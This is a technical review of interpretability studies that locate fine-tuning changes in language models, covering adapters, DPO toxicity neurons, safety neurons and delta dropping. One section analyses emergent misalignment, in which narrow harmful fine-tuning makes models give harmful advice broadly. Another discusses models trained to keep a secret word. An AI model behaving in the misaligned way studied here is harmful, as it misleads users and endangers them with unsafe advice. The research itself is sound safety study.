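A rank-one adapter avoids the problem because R is then a single number, which cancels within the only term. Ward and colleagues trained such adapters on all seven weight matrices in each layer of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion weights. The training data, s1k-1.1, consisted of 1,000 worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. This produced 192 MLP components and 256 attention components. Together they have less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the base model has weights. The adapted model achieved 73–90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three reasoning benchmarks.

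They then removed the components one at a time, and also a layer at a time, and measured how far the model's output moved from that of the intact adapter. Their measure was Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities for the next token. In its usual form,

KL(P, Q) = sum over all tokens of P(token) × log[P(token) / Q(token)]

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as Q gives less probability to tokens that are likely under P. If the intact model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the altered model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.19.

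Removing adapter contributions had the largest effects at layers 44, 45, 46 and 62. MLP components mattered more than attention components, and those on the gate matrices had the largest average effect. However, KL divergence registers any change in wording, even when the answer is just as good. Layer 62 is also next to last in a 64-layer model, so a change there reaches the output almost directly.

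The benchmarks are a better test of whether the reasoning itself suffers. Ward and colleagues removed all the attention adapters, then all the MLP adapters, with these results in per cent:

| Benchmark | Base model | Full adapter | Attention adapters removed | MLP adapters removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3 | 50.0 | 36.7 | 13.3 |
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 83.4 | 91.0 | 90.0 | 84.4 |
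| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0 | 58.1 | 51.5 | 50.5 |

With only two groups, removing one is the same as keeping the other. The MLP adapters alone therefore kept 50%, 87% and 28% of the gains on the three benchmarks. The attention adapters alone kept 13% on MATH500 and 17% on GPQA-Diamond, but with them the model scored below its base model on AIME.

The strength of this evidence varies by benchmark. AIME has only 30 questions, and the drop below the base model was from seven right answers to four. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, the model got almost the same number right without the attention adapters (102) as without the MLP adapters (100). Removing either group erased most of an 18-question gain, so that gain may depend on the two groups working together. The best evidence for the importance of the MLP adapters is from MATH500, where the model got 33 fewer questions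 right without them and five fewer without the attention adapters.

The MLP adapters in this model also have about three times as many trainable parameters as the attention adapters. There are fewer of them, but MLP matrices are larger. Without a control for this difference, the result can't show that an MLP weight matters more than an attention weight.

Nor does the ranking hold for every task. Nijasure, Chowdhury and Allan (2025), in *How Relevance Emerges*, trained adapters on three language models to rank passages by how well they answer a search query. They scored the models with NDCG, a measure that rewards putting relevant passages near the top and has a maximum of 1. Retaining only one group of adapters recovered these shares of the gain:

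| Model | Attention adapters only | MLP adapters only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 54% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 90% | 77% |

Here attention mattered more in all three models. But when Nijasure and colleagues trained adapters on the MLPs alone, the Llama model scored 0.750, almost as high as the 0.766 it reached with adapters on both attention and the MLPs. When they removed the attention adapters from the jointly trained model, it scored only 0.434. The MLP adapters could learn nearly the whole task, but they learned much less of it when trained alongside the attention adapters. A removal test measures how much a model relies on each part after a particular training run, which can differ greatly from what that part is able to learn.

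### Removing and keeping ranges of layers

Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026), in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, tested smaller parts of another passage ranker, RankLLaMA-7B. They reverted the attention weights of one head, one layer or six neighbouring layers at a time, then tried keeping the attention changes only in that part.

Both tests pointed to the middle of the 32-layer network. Reverting layers 10–18 did the most harm, and layers 14 and 29 stood out when the researchers reverted single layers. Keeping the attention changes in only six middle layers raised NDCG by more than 0.4 over the base model, compared with 0.712 for the full adapter. A separately trained version for whole documents had a similar critical region, at about layers 7–16.

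Perlman and colleagues left the MLP adapters in place throughout the network, so the six layers of attention do not account for all of that 0.4. In the three rankers that Nijasure and colleagues studied, MLP adapters alone recovered 43% to 77% of the gain, and they may account for much of it here too. This would also explain why keeping almost any single layer's attention changes gave about the same improvement. The comparison between windows is more reliable, because each window had the same MLP adapters and the same number of layers.

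Reverting a single head often did not change the ranking, so the researchers had to measure the gap between the relevant passage's score and the others' scores to detect any effect. Some regions helped when kept alone, but reverting them did little harm, which Perlman and colleagues take as a sign of redundancy. The ranking test was fairly easy, with 50 queries and randomly chosen wrong passages, and a harder test might reveal harm that this one missed.

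Removing part of an adapter can also bring back an ability that training suppressed. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) taught copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word, such as "leaf", then trained an activation oracle on the activations of each copy. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. The oracles often became worse at naming the word that was present throughout their training.

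Bersia and Gaintseva tested five oracles, each with 36 layers. Removing the adapter from layers 18–23 raised the probability that each oracle assigned to the secret word, by factors of 1.5 to 3.0. Removing it from layers 12–17 also raised the probability in all five. The probability fell almost to zero when they removed the adapter from layers 0–5, as it did when they removed the whole adapter. They had inserted the other model's activations at layer 18, where the earliest layers could not process them directly, so the fall more likely came from damage to how the oracle handled the question or formed an answer. The middle layers are a plausible location for the blind spot, but each figure comes from only 20 test inputs, and the experiment compared layer ranges without random controls.

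### Heads shared by three misaligned models

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated situations. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether different harmful training sets produce this effect through the same attention heads. They trained three adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

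To find the relevant heads, they first built a measure of misalignment inside the model. They took 50 prompts, each with an acceptable and a misaligned answer, and ran both answers through each tuned model. At each layer, they subtracted the average residual stream for the acceptable answers from the average for the misaligned ones to get a "misalignment direction". They chose to measure at layer 23 of 36 because fine-tuning had clearly moved all three models towards this direction there.

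They then ran the base model and pasted in the tuned model's output for one head at a time. Each head's score, its restoration, was the resulting movement towards the misalignment direction:

restoration = cos(patched base state, direction) − cos(base state, direction)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The researchers scored all 368 heads in the layers before layer 23 and kept the top five for each model. Three heads were in all three lists: heads 1 and 4 of layer 21 and head 3 of layer 18.

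Three random sets of five heads would all have a head in common less than once in a thousand tries. But the rankings were not independent. All three models were fine-tuned from the same base, and the medical model generated all the answers used to define the directions. Every selected head was also in layers 17–22, close to the point of measurement. The overlap is good evidence that fine-tuning on different harmful topics changes the output of the same late heads in this base model, but it is little evidence about other models.

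The next test was whether these heads affect what the models write. As each tuned model generated answers, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of its five selected heads with the outputs the base model computed for the same text. They did the same with ten random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads per layer as the selected set. Another language model judged the answers, counting as misaligned only those that were both harmful and coherent:

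| Training topic | Tuned model | Five selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

In each model, removing the adapter's contributions to the selected heads reduced misalignment more than removing them from any of the ten random sets of heads. The number of coherent answers rose in all three models, so they had not merely become incoherent. The number of correct answers to 30 simple mathematics questions changed by at most one.

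The test set had only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each under every condition. Extra answers to the same prompt are little help in predicting how the models would respond to new ones, so the uncertainty estimates come from resampling prompts. For the medical model, the advantage over random heads was 10.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 20.2. The financial and sports results are much more certain, with advantages of 42.8 and 31.5 points and intervals entirely above 19.

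This experiment replaced the selected heads' activations, not their weights, so at those heads it also removed the effects of every adapter in earlier layers. The heads themselves might have changed very little and only passed on a signal that earlier layers had learned to produce. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their method does not isolate the weight changes responsible. The single-head results of Perlman and colleagues suggest that reverting the weights of the same five heads could have a much smaller effect. It would also be hard to revert only those heads in this model, because the two shared heads in layer 21 use the same keys and values as six other heads.

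The same limit applies to a further test, in which the researchers moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one tuned model to another. They measured how strongly the receiving model preferred the misaligned answer in each of nine fixed pairs. They first replaced its three heads' outputs with the base model's, which weakened the preference, and then with those of a differently trained model. On average, the donor's outputs restored between 59% of the lost preference (medical model's heads in the financial model) and 119% (sports model's heads in the medical model). The three heads thus have similar effects across the models, at least on these answers, but the similarity may come from earlier layers.

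Much of the misalignment did not depend on the selected heads. Inserting the five heads' outputs into the base model moved it only 22% of the way to the tuned model's position along the misalignment direction for medical advice, 48% for financial advice and 52% for sports. The replacement test also had the smallest effect on the medical model, removing about 41% of its misaligned answers, compared with roughly three quarters for the other two models. After the replacement, which left its MLP adapters and all its other heads in place, the medical model still gave misaligned answers 22.9% of the time.

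## The case that the change is spread over many small shifts

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour greatly while barely changing any single weight. The distributed view holds that the new behaviour is the sum of many small changes, so reverting a few components would restore little of the old behaviour. The main dispute over this view is about training that makes models safer or less toxic.

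### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

Much of this work studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(β × [log P − log N])

P is the probability that the model now gives the preferred answer, divided by the probability that a frozen copy of the base model gives it. N is the same ratio for the rejected answer, σ maps any number to a value between zero and one, and β is a fixed scale. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, both relative to the base model.

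In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. Each training pair contained a harmless preferred text and a toxic rejected one. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

To find the neurons involved, the researchers trained a probe, a direction in the residual stream that separates toxic comments from harmless ones, and looked for neurons that write in nearly the same direction. Several of these neurons promote swear words and insults. Their weights barely changed during DPO, so they could still write toxic content, but they fired less because the vectors reaching them had shifted.

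Later papers cite this work for the claim that DPO mainly dampens a few toxic neurons, but Lee and colleagues also traced the shift in those neurons' incoming vectors to small changes in a great many neurons in earlier layers. Most of these earlier neurons were inactive, and in GPT-2 an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation, not zero. If its activation is −0.1 and its output vector moves by 0.01 towards toxicity, it pushes the residual stream 0.001 away from toxicity. In this account, thousands of such pushes add up to silence the few toxic neurons.

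In a check, multiplying the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten brought the toxicity score back up to 0.458. This is good evidence that these neurons can make the model produce toxic text, but weaker evidence that DPO works by silencing them, because a tenfold boost might overwhelm a change that acts mostly through other neurons.

### How much the toxic neurons account for

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, directly measured the toxic neurons' share of the reduction in toxicity in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024, revised 2025). They applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B and tested each model on the same 1,199 prompts. They scored toxicity with a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. Lee and colleagues used a different classifier, so the two papers' scores are not comparable.

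They trained a toxicity probe for each model, with an accuracy of at least 91%, and used it to calculate how much less toxicity each neuron writes after DPO:

reduction = (a_base × d_base − a_DPO × d_DPO) · w / ‖w‖

Here a is the neuron's average activation over all the prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt, d is the vector it writes, and w is the probe. Suppose a neuron's vector extends 0.3 along the toxic direction and its average activation falls from 2.0 to 1.8. Its contribution to toxicity then falls by 0.06, from 0.60 to 0.54.

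The researchers defined the toxic neurons as the 256 whose vectors point most nearly in the probe's direction. They ran the base model with each of these neurons fixed at its average activation from the DPO model, and scored the resulting text. In GPT-2, DPO lowered the score from 0.545 to 0.210, a drop of 0.335. Patching the toxic neurons lowered it to 0.465, a drop of 0.080, so they account for 24% of DPO's effect. The last column of the table gives the result of patching a much larger set.

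| Model | Base | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | All toxicity-reducing neurons patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% | 0.138 |

These results rule out the toxic neurons as the main explanation, at least for what this test measures, but they don't make those neurons unimportant. In Mistral, 256 neurons are less than 0.06% of the total, so a 16% share is far out of proportion to their number. The results do not include a comparison with 256 random neurons, which would show how much of this share is specific to toxic ones.

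The shares also depend on the method. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, an earlier version of the study, attributed 31.8% of the reduction to deactivating toxic neurons. The later test sets a neuron's activation to the same average value at every token. A neuron that normally activates strongly on one word in fifty therefore loses that peak entirely, although DPO might only have lowered it.

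Inserting DPO activations into the base model measures how much of DPO's effect they reproduce. To measure how much of the effect is lost without them, a researcher would run the DPO model and return the same 256 neurons to their base activations. This could give quite a different share, because the rest of the network would be in its DPO state. Reverting the neurons' weights would probably do very little, since DPO hardly changed them.

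### Shifts in opposite directions

DPO slightly changed the activations of neurons throughout the MLP layers. Between 52% and 58% of them, depending on the model, wrote less toxicity afterwards. The rest wrote more. Yang and colleagues sorted the toxicity-reducing neurons into four groups:

| Direction the neuron writes in | Activation in the base model | Change under DPO | Share in GPT-2 | Share in Llama-3.1-8B |
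|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Toxic | Negative | Falls further below zero | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Anti-toxic | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Anti-toxic | Negative | Rises towards zero | 50.9% | 25.5% |

Patching all four groups of neurons into the base model lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and produced 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and 94% in Gemma. But the groups are very large. The vectors that neurons write hardly changed, so the groups cover essentially the only four ways a neuron could come to write less toxicity. They therefore contain every neuron that did, which is 239,460 neurons in Llama.

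This selection makes the close match with DPO less impressive. Suppose that 52 neurons each lower toxicity by 1 and 48 each raise it by 1. The full change lowers toxicity by 4, but patching only the helpful neurons lowers it by 52. Leaving out the neurons that raised toxicity helped the patched models in the same way. When the researchers patched only those neurons, toxicity rose in all four models, from 0.545 to 0.853 in GPT-2. Patching both sets of neurons together would be a fairer test of whether average MLP shifts reproduce DPO. Patching the four groups also reduced the overlap between the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real ones, from 0.225 to 0.207 in Llama, whereas DPO barely reduced it.

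In Llama, a group's share of DPO's effect depends heavily on which other groups the researcher has already patched. Patching the first group, about 61,000 neurons that write toxicity and have positive activations, produced only 3% of the effect. Patching two groups produced 12%, three produced 41%, and all four produced 85%. The final group added 44 percentage points, though it is about the same size as the first.

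The researchers also tried to reproduce DPO's effect without using any activations from the DPO model. They chose the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with the probe and changed each activation by 1% in the direction that should reduce toxicity. The resulting toxicity scores were 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, all at least as low as after DPO. This is the most direct evidence that very small shifts are enough when they act together. It does not establish that DPO works this way, because the size and direction of DPO's own shifts had almost no correlation with how toxic a neuron's output was.

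Lee and colleagues suggest that preference training makes many small changes because the comparison with the frozen base model discourages large ones. That may be part of the reason, but it can't be all of it, because Panigrahi and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning with AdamW, which has no such comparison, also produced changes that a sparse graft could not capture.

### Safety neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*. They report that intervening on about 5% of neurons restores 90% of the safety that DPO adds. They trained Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Gemma-7b first on ordinary conversations and then, with DPO, to prefer harmless answers to harmful ones. The base model here is therefore the version trained on conversations, before DPO.

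They chose neurons by how much their activations changed, without considering what the neurons write. They had the base model answer 200 prompts, ran both models on the resulting text, and calculated a change score for each neuron:

change score = √[average over tokens of (a_base − a_DPO)²]

The 20,000 neurons with the highest scores became the "safety neurons". They make up 5.7% of the neurons in Llama2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma.

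To test them, the researchers used a method they call dynamic activation patching. At each step they run the DPO model on the text so far and save the activations of the chosen neurons. They then run the base model on the same text with those activations pasted in, add the token it predicts to the text, and repeat. Unlike the averages in the toxicity study, the pasted values change with every token.

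A separate model gave each answer a cost score, on which lower is safer. On BeaverTails, a set of questions likely to draw harmful answers, Gemma scored −8.2 before DPO, −13.6 after it and −12.6 with the safety neurons patched. The last figure is 93% of the DPO score, but Gemma already had 60% of that score without any patching. As a share of the improvement, the patch recovered 4.4 / 5.4, or 81%. The same calculation for all three models and four test sets gives:

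| Test set | Llama2-7b | Mistral-7b | Gemma-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 102% | 97% | 81% |
| RedTeam | 104% | 87% | 67% |
| HarmBench | 81% | 82% | 71% |
| JailBreakLLMs | 80% | 74% | 77% |

"Over 90%" thus overstates the recovery in most of these cases, although regaining two thirds or more of the improvement from so few neurons is still substantial. The choice of neurons clearly mattered. When Chen and colleagues patched 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer, safety did not improve. By contrast, matched random subsets of weights in CLIP had regained over half of the improvement in loss. Sets of 20,000 neurons from further down the ranking also had much less effect. The selection was stable across random seeds, as the lists from five training runs overlapped by more than 95%.

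The training method may have favoured this result. Chen and colleagues used (IA)³, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a multiplier for each neuron's activation. They applied it only to the MLPs, so every trained change acted through the neurons they were patching. Full fine-tuning can also change attention and the vectors that neurons write. The pasted activations also carry the effects of changes in earlier layers, as with the attention heads of the misaligned models. Resetting the multipliers of the 20,000 neurons to 1 in the DPO model would be a simple test of whether the safer behaviour depends on them.

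### Whether the two findings conflict

The two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest. Yang and colleagues' smaller set has 256 neurons, and their larger one has more than half of the network. Chen and colleagues' set of 20,000 falls in between, at nearly 80 times the size of the smaller one. Both studies include Mistral-7B, and a single model could easily produce both results, with 256 neurons giving 16% of one effect and 20,000 giving 74–97% of another.

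The two studies also test different behaviours. Continuing an offensive sentence without swearing may require little more than avoiding certain words, while answering a dangerous request safely involves recognising the request and writing a different sort of answer. One study scores the probability that a text is toxic, while the other uses an open-ended rating of harm. One study also pasted in averaged activations, while the other used activations specific to each token.

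I would expect the selection rule to explain much of the remaining gap.

A neuron that writes in a toxic direction may change little under DPO. Neurons that change a great deal may have no obvious link to safety, and some of the top safety neurons in Llama2 promote food words, conjunctions or closing brackets. Both studies are therefore evidence against the idea that DPO works mainly through a few neurons with a recognisably harmful meaning. Ranking the neurons in the toxicity models by change score would show how concentrated the change is among the other neurons.

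### Dropping most of the delta at random

Evidence that the change is spread over many weights also comes from model merging, in which developers add the deltas of several fine-tuned models to one base model. The deltas interfere with one another, so Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, looked for a way to make them sparser. Their method, DARE ("drop and rescale"), sets each entry of the delta to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. When it drops 90% of the entries, the rest become ten times as large.

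Randomly dropping weight changes is safe only when many of them contribute to the output. Suppose 1,000 changes each add 0.01, for a total of 10. Keeping a random tenth leaves about 100 changes, which add 1, and multiplying by ten restores the total to about 10, give or take 1. If the same total comes from ten changes that add 1 each, keeping a random tenth leaves one change on average, and about a third of the time it leaves none.

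In most of the models that Yu and colleagues tested, dropping 90% of the delta did little harm. Dropping 99% also did little harm to a 70-billion-parameter mathematics model, though it did harm the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. DARE usually did better than keeping only the largest changes, which fits the view that the small changes matter collectively.

DARE rescales the remaining changes to compensate for the dropped ones. Without rescaling, dropping just 30% or 40% of the delta noticeably reduced performance, so the results don't show that 90% of the delta is useless. DARE is also not strictly a reversion, because the surviving weights take values that neither the base model nor the tuned model had. The method fails when the changes are large. When the researchers measured one coding model's delta from a base model that predated a long additional round of training on code, dropping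 10% of that delta reduced the model's score on a programming test from 63.41 to zero.

### Later tests of random dropping

*DARE the Extreme* (2024) confirmed that performance suffers at high drop rates and derived a bound on the error, which grows in proportion to 1/√(1 − p) at most. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, turned this kind of analysis into a prediction for the whole model. If k is the share of entries kept,

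relative damage ≈ (1 − k) / (k × ρ)

The relative damage is the KL divergence between the thinned and full tuned models, divided by the divergence between the tuned and base models. The number ρ is the delta's effect on the model's predictions, divided by the average effect of the same delta after its plus and minus signs are shuffled at random. ρ is high when many changes push the predictions the same way. For 1,000 equal changes that all add to one output, ρ is 1,000, and keeping a tenth of them gives a relative damage of 9 / 1,000.

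Shiromani tested the formula on six released models. A small OLMo-2 model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers had a ρ of 474. The formula predicted damage of 1.9% with a tenth of the delta kept and 21% with a hundredth kept, and the measured damage was 2.0% and 22%. The DPO stage of the same model had a ρ of 1,012. Its measured damage was about 1.6% with a tenth kept and 17% with a hundredth kept, which is 1.75 times the prediction. Deltas from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, typically had a ρ below about 6 and broke down with a tenth kept.

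Preference training thus produces the kind of delta that random dropping harms least, which supports the distributed view of DPO. But by the same formula, a delta of only 8,500 equally important changes, about the size of the largest sparse grafts in RoBERTa, would suffer just 1.2% damage when only a hundredth of them are kept, provided the formula still held after such a large rescaling. Surviving DARE therefore rules out a change that depends on a handful of weights, but it can't distinguish one spread over thousands of weights from one spread over hundreds of millions.

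Counting the weights that changed doesn't show how widely the change is spread either, because the count depends on the precision at which the weights are stored. In the released OLMo-2 DPO model, 47.9% of the weights are identical to their values before DPO. Shiromani repeated the training at higher precision, and rounding the results to the released model's 16-bit format left almost exactly the same share unchanged, so much of the apparent sparsity comes from rounding.

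Heavily trained models are a harder case for DARE. In *D-QRELO*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics datasets of different sizes and found that the average change per weight was more than four times as large with 14 million examples as with 100,000. Across five extensively fine-tuned models, keeping a random eighth of the delta lost 86% of the improvement, while keeping the largest eighth lost 53%. Yu and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Li and colleagues do not say whether they rescaled the randomly kept changes, and one would expect a poor result without rescaling.

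Other recent results are more favourable to random selection. In *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025), dropping supervised updates at random worked about as well as choosing which to drop by their importance to reinforcement learning. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) reports that keeping 10–30% of a delta's entries preserves nearly all of its performance.

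*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) goes further by choosing the weights before training. The researchers trained only a random 0.05% to 1% of a model's weights by reinforcement learning and froze the rest. On two mathematics tests and a sorting task, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did about as well as when all their weights were trained. Performance fell sharply when only 0.01% were trained. The researchers tried five random sets at each size, which means many different small sets could learn the same task. Ordinary training may still spread the change across all the weights. But since a small set can produce a new behaviour without being special, finding one is weak evidence of where unrestricted training would have put the change.

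## Telling where a behaviour is written from where it shows

An attention head can act differently after fine-tuning because its own weights changed or because earlier layers send it different input. If a researcher replaces that head's output with the base model's and the behaviour disappears, either explanation fits. The late heads that Haseeb and Tahir found in three misaligned models, for instance, may only have passed on what earlier layers had learned.

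### A component's own change and the change it inherits

Write a component's output as f(weights, input). The tuned model computes f(tuned, tuned input). Reverting the component's weights gives f(base, tuned input), because everything before it stays tuned. Pasting in the base model's activation gives f(base, base input). Two subtractions separate the explanations:

own change = f(tuned, tuned input) − f(base, tuned input)

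inherited change = f(base, tuned input) − f(base, base input)

A component's own change and the change it inherits from earlier layers add up to the whole difference between its outputs in the two models, which is what activation patching removes. In the toy case at the start, the tuned matrix produced (6, 2), the reverted matrix (2, 2) and the pasted activation (1, 2). The matrix's own change is the difference between the first two, (4, 0), and its inherited change is the difference between the last two, (1, 0). A component with no change of its own is a pure relay. Pasting in its old activation can remove the behaviour, but reverting its weights has no effect.

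The subtraction is exact only when the text is fixed. Otherwise, reverting a component can change the words the model generates, which changes the component's later inputs. If a researcher reverts several layers together, only the earliest still receives the same input as it does in the tuned model.

One combination is left, f(tuned, base input), which is what a researcher gets by transplanting a component's tuned weights into the base model. In the toy case, the tuned matrix turns (1, 2) into (4, 2). Its new weights are thus worth (3, 0) on the base input but (4, 0) on the tuned input. The extra (1, 0) appears only when the new weights meet the new input:

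joint effect = [f(tuned, tuned input) − f(base, tuned input)] − [f(tuned, base input) − f(base, base input)]

For a plain matrix, this is the weight delta multiplied by the change in the input.

In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) measured the joint effect for large blocks of layers. He split each model's layers about 60% of the way up and combined the early layers of the base or tuned model with the late layers of either. At the first token where the two models disagreed, he recorded the lead of the tuned model's choice over the base model's in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The table shows how much this lead grew when tuned late layers replaced the base ones.

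| Models | Gain with base early layers | Gain with tuned early layers | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, on mathematics prompts | 3.43 | 3.28 | −0.15 |
| Five instruction-tuned models (average) | 0.76 | 2.44 | 1.68 |

OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for mathematics. Its fine-tuned late layers work just as well when the early layers are reverted to their weights from before that training. In the instruction-tuned models, about two thirds of the late layers' effect depends on the early layers having changed too.

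Transplanting only the early half or only the late half of the weight changes into the base model leaves out their joint effect, which needs both halves. Reverting either half in the tuned model removes that effect, so the drop in the behaviour measured for each half includes all of it. A low score for a transplanted component therefore doesn't prove that its weight changes contribute nothing, since they may need changes elsewhere to work.

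Even adapters trained to give identical outputs can have different joint effects. Zhou trained pairs of low-rank adapters on the same answers in four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One adapter in each pair learned to respond to ordinary requests for a format, and the other to made-up codes such as "DAX". In all six pairs of training runs, the joint effect was larger for the adapter trained on codes, by an average of 5.56 logits for Qwen3-4B and 4.18 for Llama-3.1-8B. A plausible reason is that the base model can already interpret a request for JSON, while early layers have to learn which format a code stands for before late layers can produce it.

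### Splitting every layer of a model in two

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, apply the same subtraction to whole layers. Let x be the residual stream entering a layer of the tuned model, and let f be what the layer adds to it:

pre-training part = f_base(x)

fine-tuning part = f_tuned(x) − f_base(x)

Adding both parts to x gives exactly the input to the next layer. The fine-tuning part is the change that comes from tuning the layer itself. The pre-training part, despite its name, contains the inherited change, because it is the base layer's response to a stream that earlier tuned layers have already altered. If tuning layer 5 introduced a harmful behaviour and layer 20 only passes it on, the behaviour shows up in layer 20's pre-training part.

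Multiplying the fine-tuning part of one layer by zero reverts that layer. Nuti and colleagues instead multiplied the fine-tuning parts of all layers by the same factor, between 0.75 and 1.25. Raising the factor to 1.25 increased Llama 2 13B's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. Choosing the best factor for each subject also improved scores on 71% of the subjects in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The fine-tuning parts therefore affect behaviour, but scaling them all at once can't show which layer matters.

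To measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a response, they add up each part over all layers at the last token and compare the sizes:

tuning contribution = size of fine-tuning sum / (size of pre-training sum + size of fine-tuning sum)

Comparing only the final states of the two models can give a different result from measuring the tuning contribution. Nuti and colleagues prompted Llama 2 7B with a growing number of example refusals followed by a harmless question. As the number of examples grew, the tuning contribution rose, while the relative difference between the models' final states at first fell. Neither measure establishes what caused a behaviour, because a layer can add a large vector unrelated to it.

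They also prove that small fine-tuning parts keep the two models' final states close together. But the bound includes the factor (1 + K)ᴸ, where K limits how much a base layer can magnify a difference in its input and L is the number of layers. With K = 1 and 32 layers, the factor is over four billion, so the bound still allows a tiny change in an early layer to become a large inherited change in later layers.

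### Transplanting single heads and neurons

Sun and colleagues developed Weight Patching to find the individual heads and neurons whose own weights carry a new ability. The method copies one component's tuned weights into the base model and measures how much of the ability the base model gains. They studied instruction following in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B.

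The tasks came from IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check. The model had to write entirely in capitals, avoid commas, add a title, divide the answer into sections, put it in quotation marks or highlight a given number of sections. A model can obey such an instruction in many wordings, so Sun and colleagues compared internal activations instead of texts. They ran the tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and averaged the difference in the residual stream at a fixed token position, which gave one "instruction direction" per layer. They then added each direction to the base model's residual stream and kept the one that best restored the behaviour. By default they measured at layer 17 of 28 in the smallest model, layer 20 of 32 in the middle one and layer 27 of 40 in the largest.

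Let alignment be the similarity between a model's residual stream at that layer and the instruction direction. A component's restoration score is

score = [alignment(base with tuned component) − alignment(base)] / [alignment(tuned) − alignment(base)]

averaged over prompts. This is the recovery formula, applied to an internal state instead of a test result. If alignment is 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 in the tuned model and 0.3 after the transplant, the score is 0.25.

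For comparison, Sun and colleagues also pasted the tuned model's activation into the base model at the same component and calculated the score in the same way. The transplant inserts f(tuned, base input), whereas the pasted activation is f(tuned, tuned input). A relay can therefore score highly when they paste its activation and close to zero when they transplant its weights.

On the all-capitals task in the 3B model, the two methods picked out mostly different components. Activation patching favoured attention heads in the middle layers and some nearby neurons, while weight patching favoured neurons in the shallow layers. The two larger Llama models showed a similar separation.

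Sun and colleagues then tested groups of top-ranked components on the task itself. Ablating a few of the heads chosen by activation patching badly damaged the tuned model's performance, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little. Ablating the shallow neurons chosen by weight patching did more damage, and restoring them recovered much more. They conclude that the neurons are likely sources and that the heads collect and route the signal.

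The pattern seen in the heads could come from a relay or from a head whose changed weights work only on a changed input. The ablation result can't distinguish between these if the ablation removes a head's whole output, because the tuned model would then also lose whatever the head did before fine-tuning. Reverting only the heads' weights in the tuned model would be a better test. If the model still followed the instruction, the heads' own changes would be unnecessary. The researchers also found that the important heads pay more attention to the instruction in the tuned model than the matching heads do in the base model, but either new weights or new inputs could cause this too.

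### Tracing the heads' suppliers

If the heads relay a signal from the shallow neurons, tracing back from the heads should lead to those neurons. Sun and colleagues took the 20 heads that scored highest in activation patching and calculated which change to each head's input would most increase alignment. They then looked for the 200 earlier neurons whose weight changes pushed that input most strongly in that direction.

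Averaged over the six tasks, the list traced from the best-matching head shared 54–57% of its neurons with the weight-patching list, depending on the model. Over all 20 heads, the average was 34–37%. Two random lists would share almost no neurons, since the layers below the yardstick in the 3B model contain well over 100,000. But some overlap was likely because both methods favour neurons whose weight changes increase the same alignment score. The result supports a connection between these neurons and heads but doesn't independently confirm that the neurons are the source.

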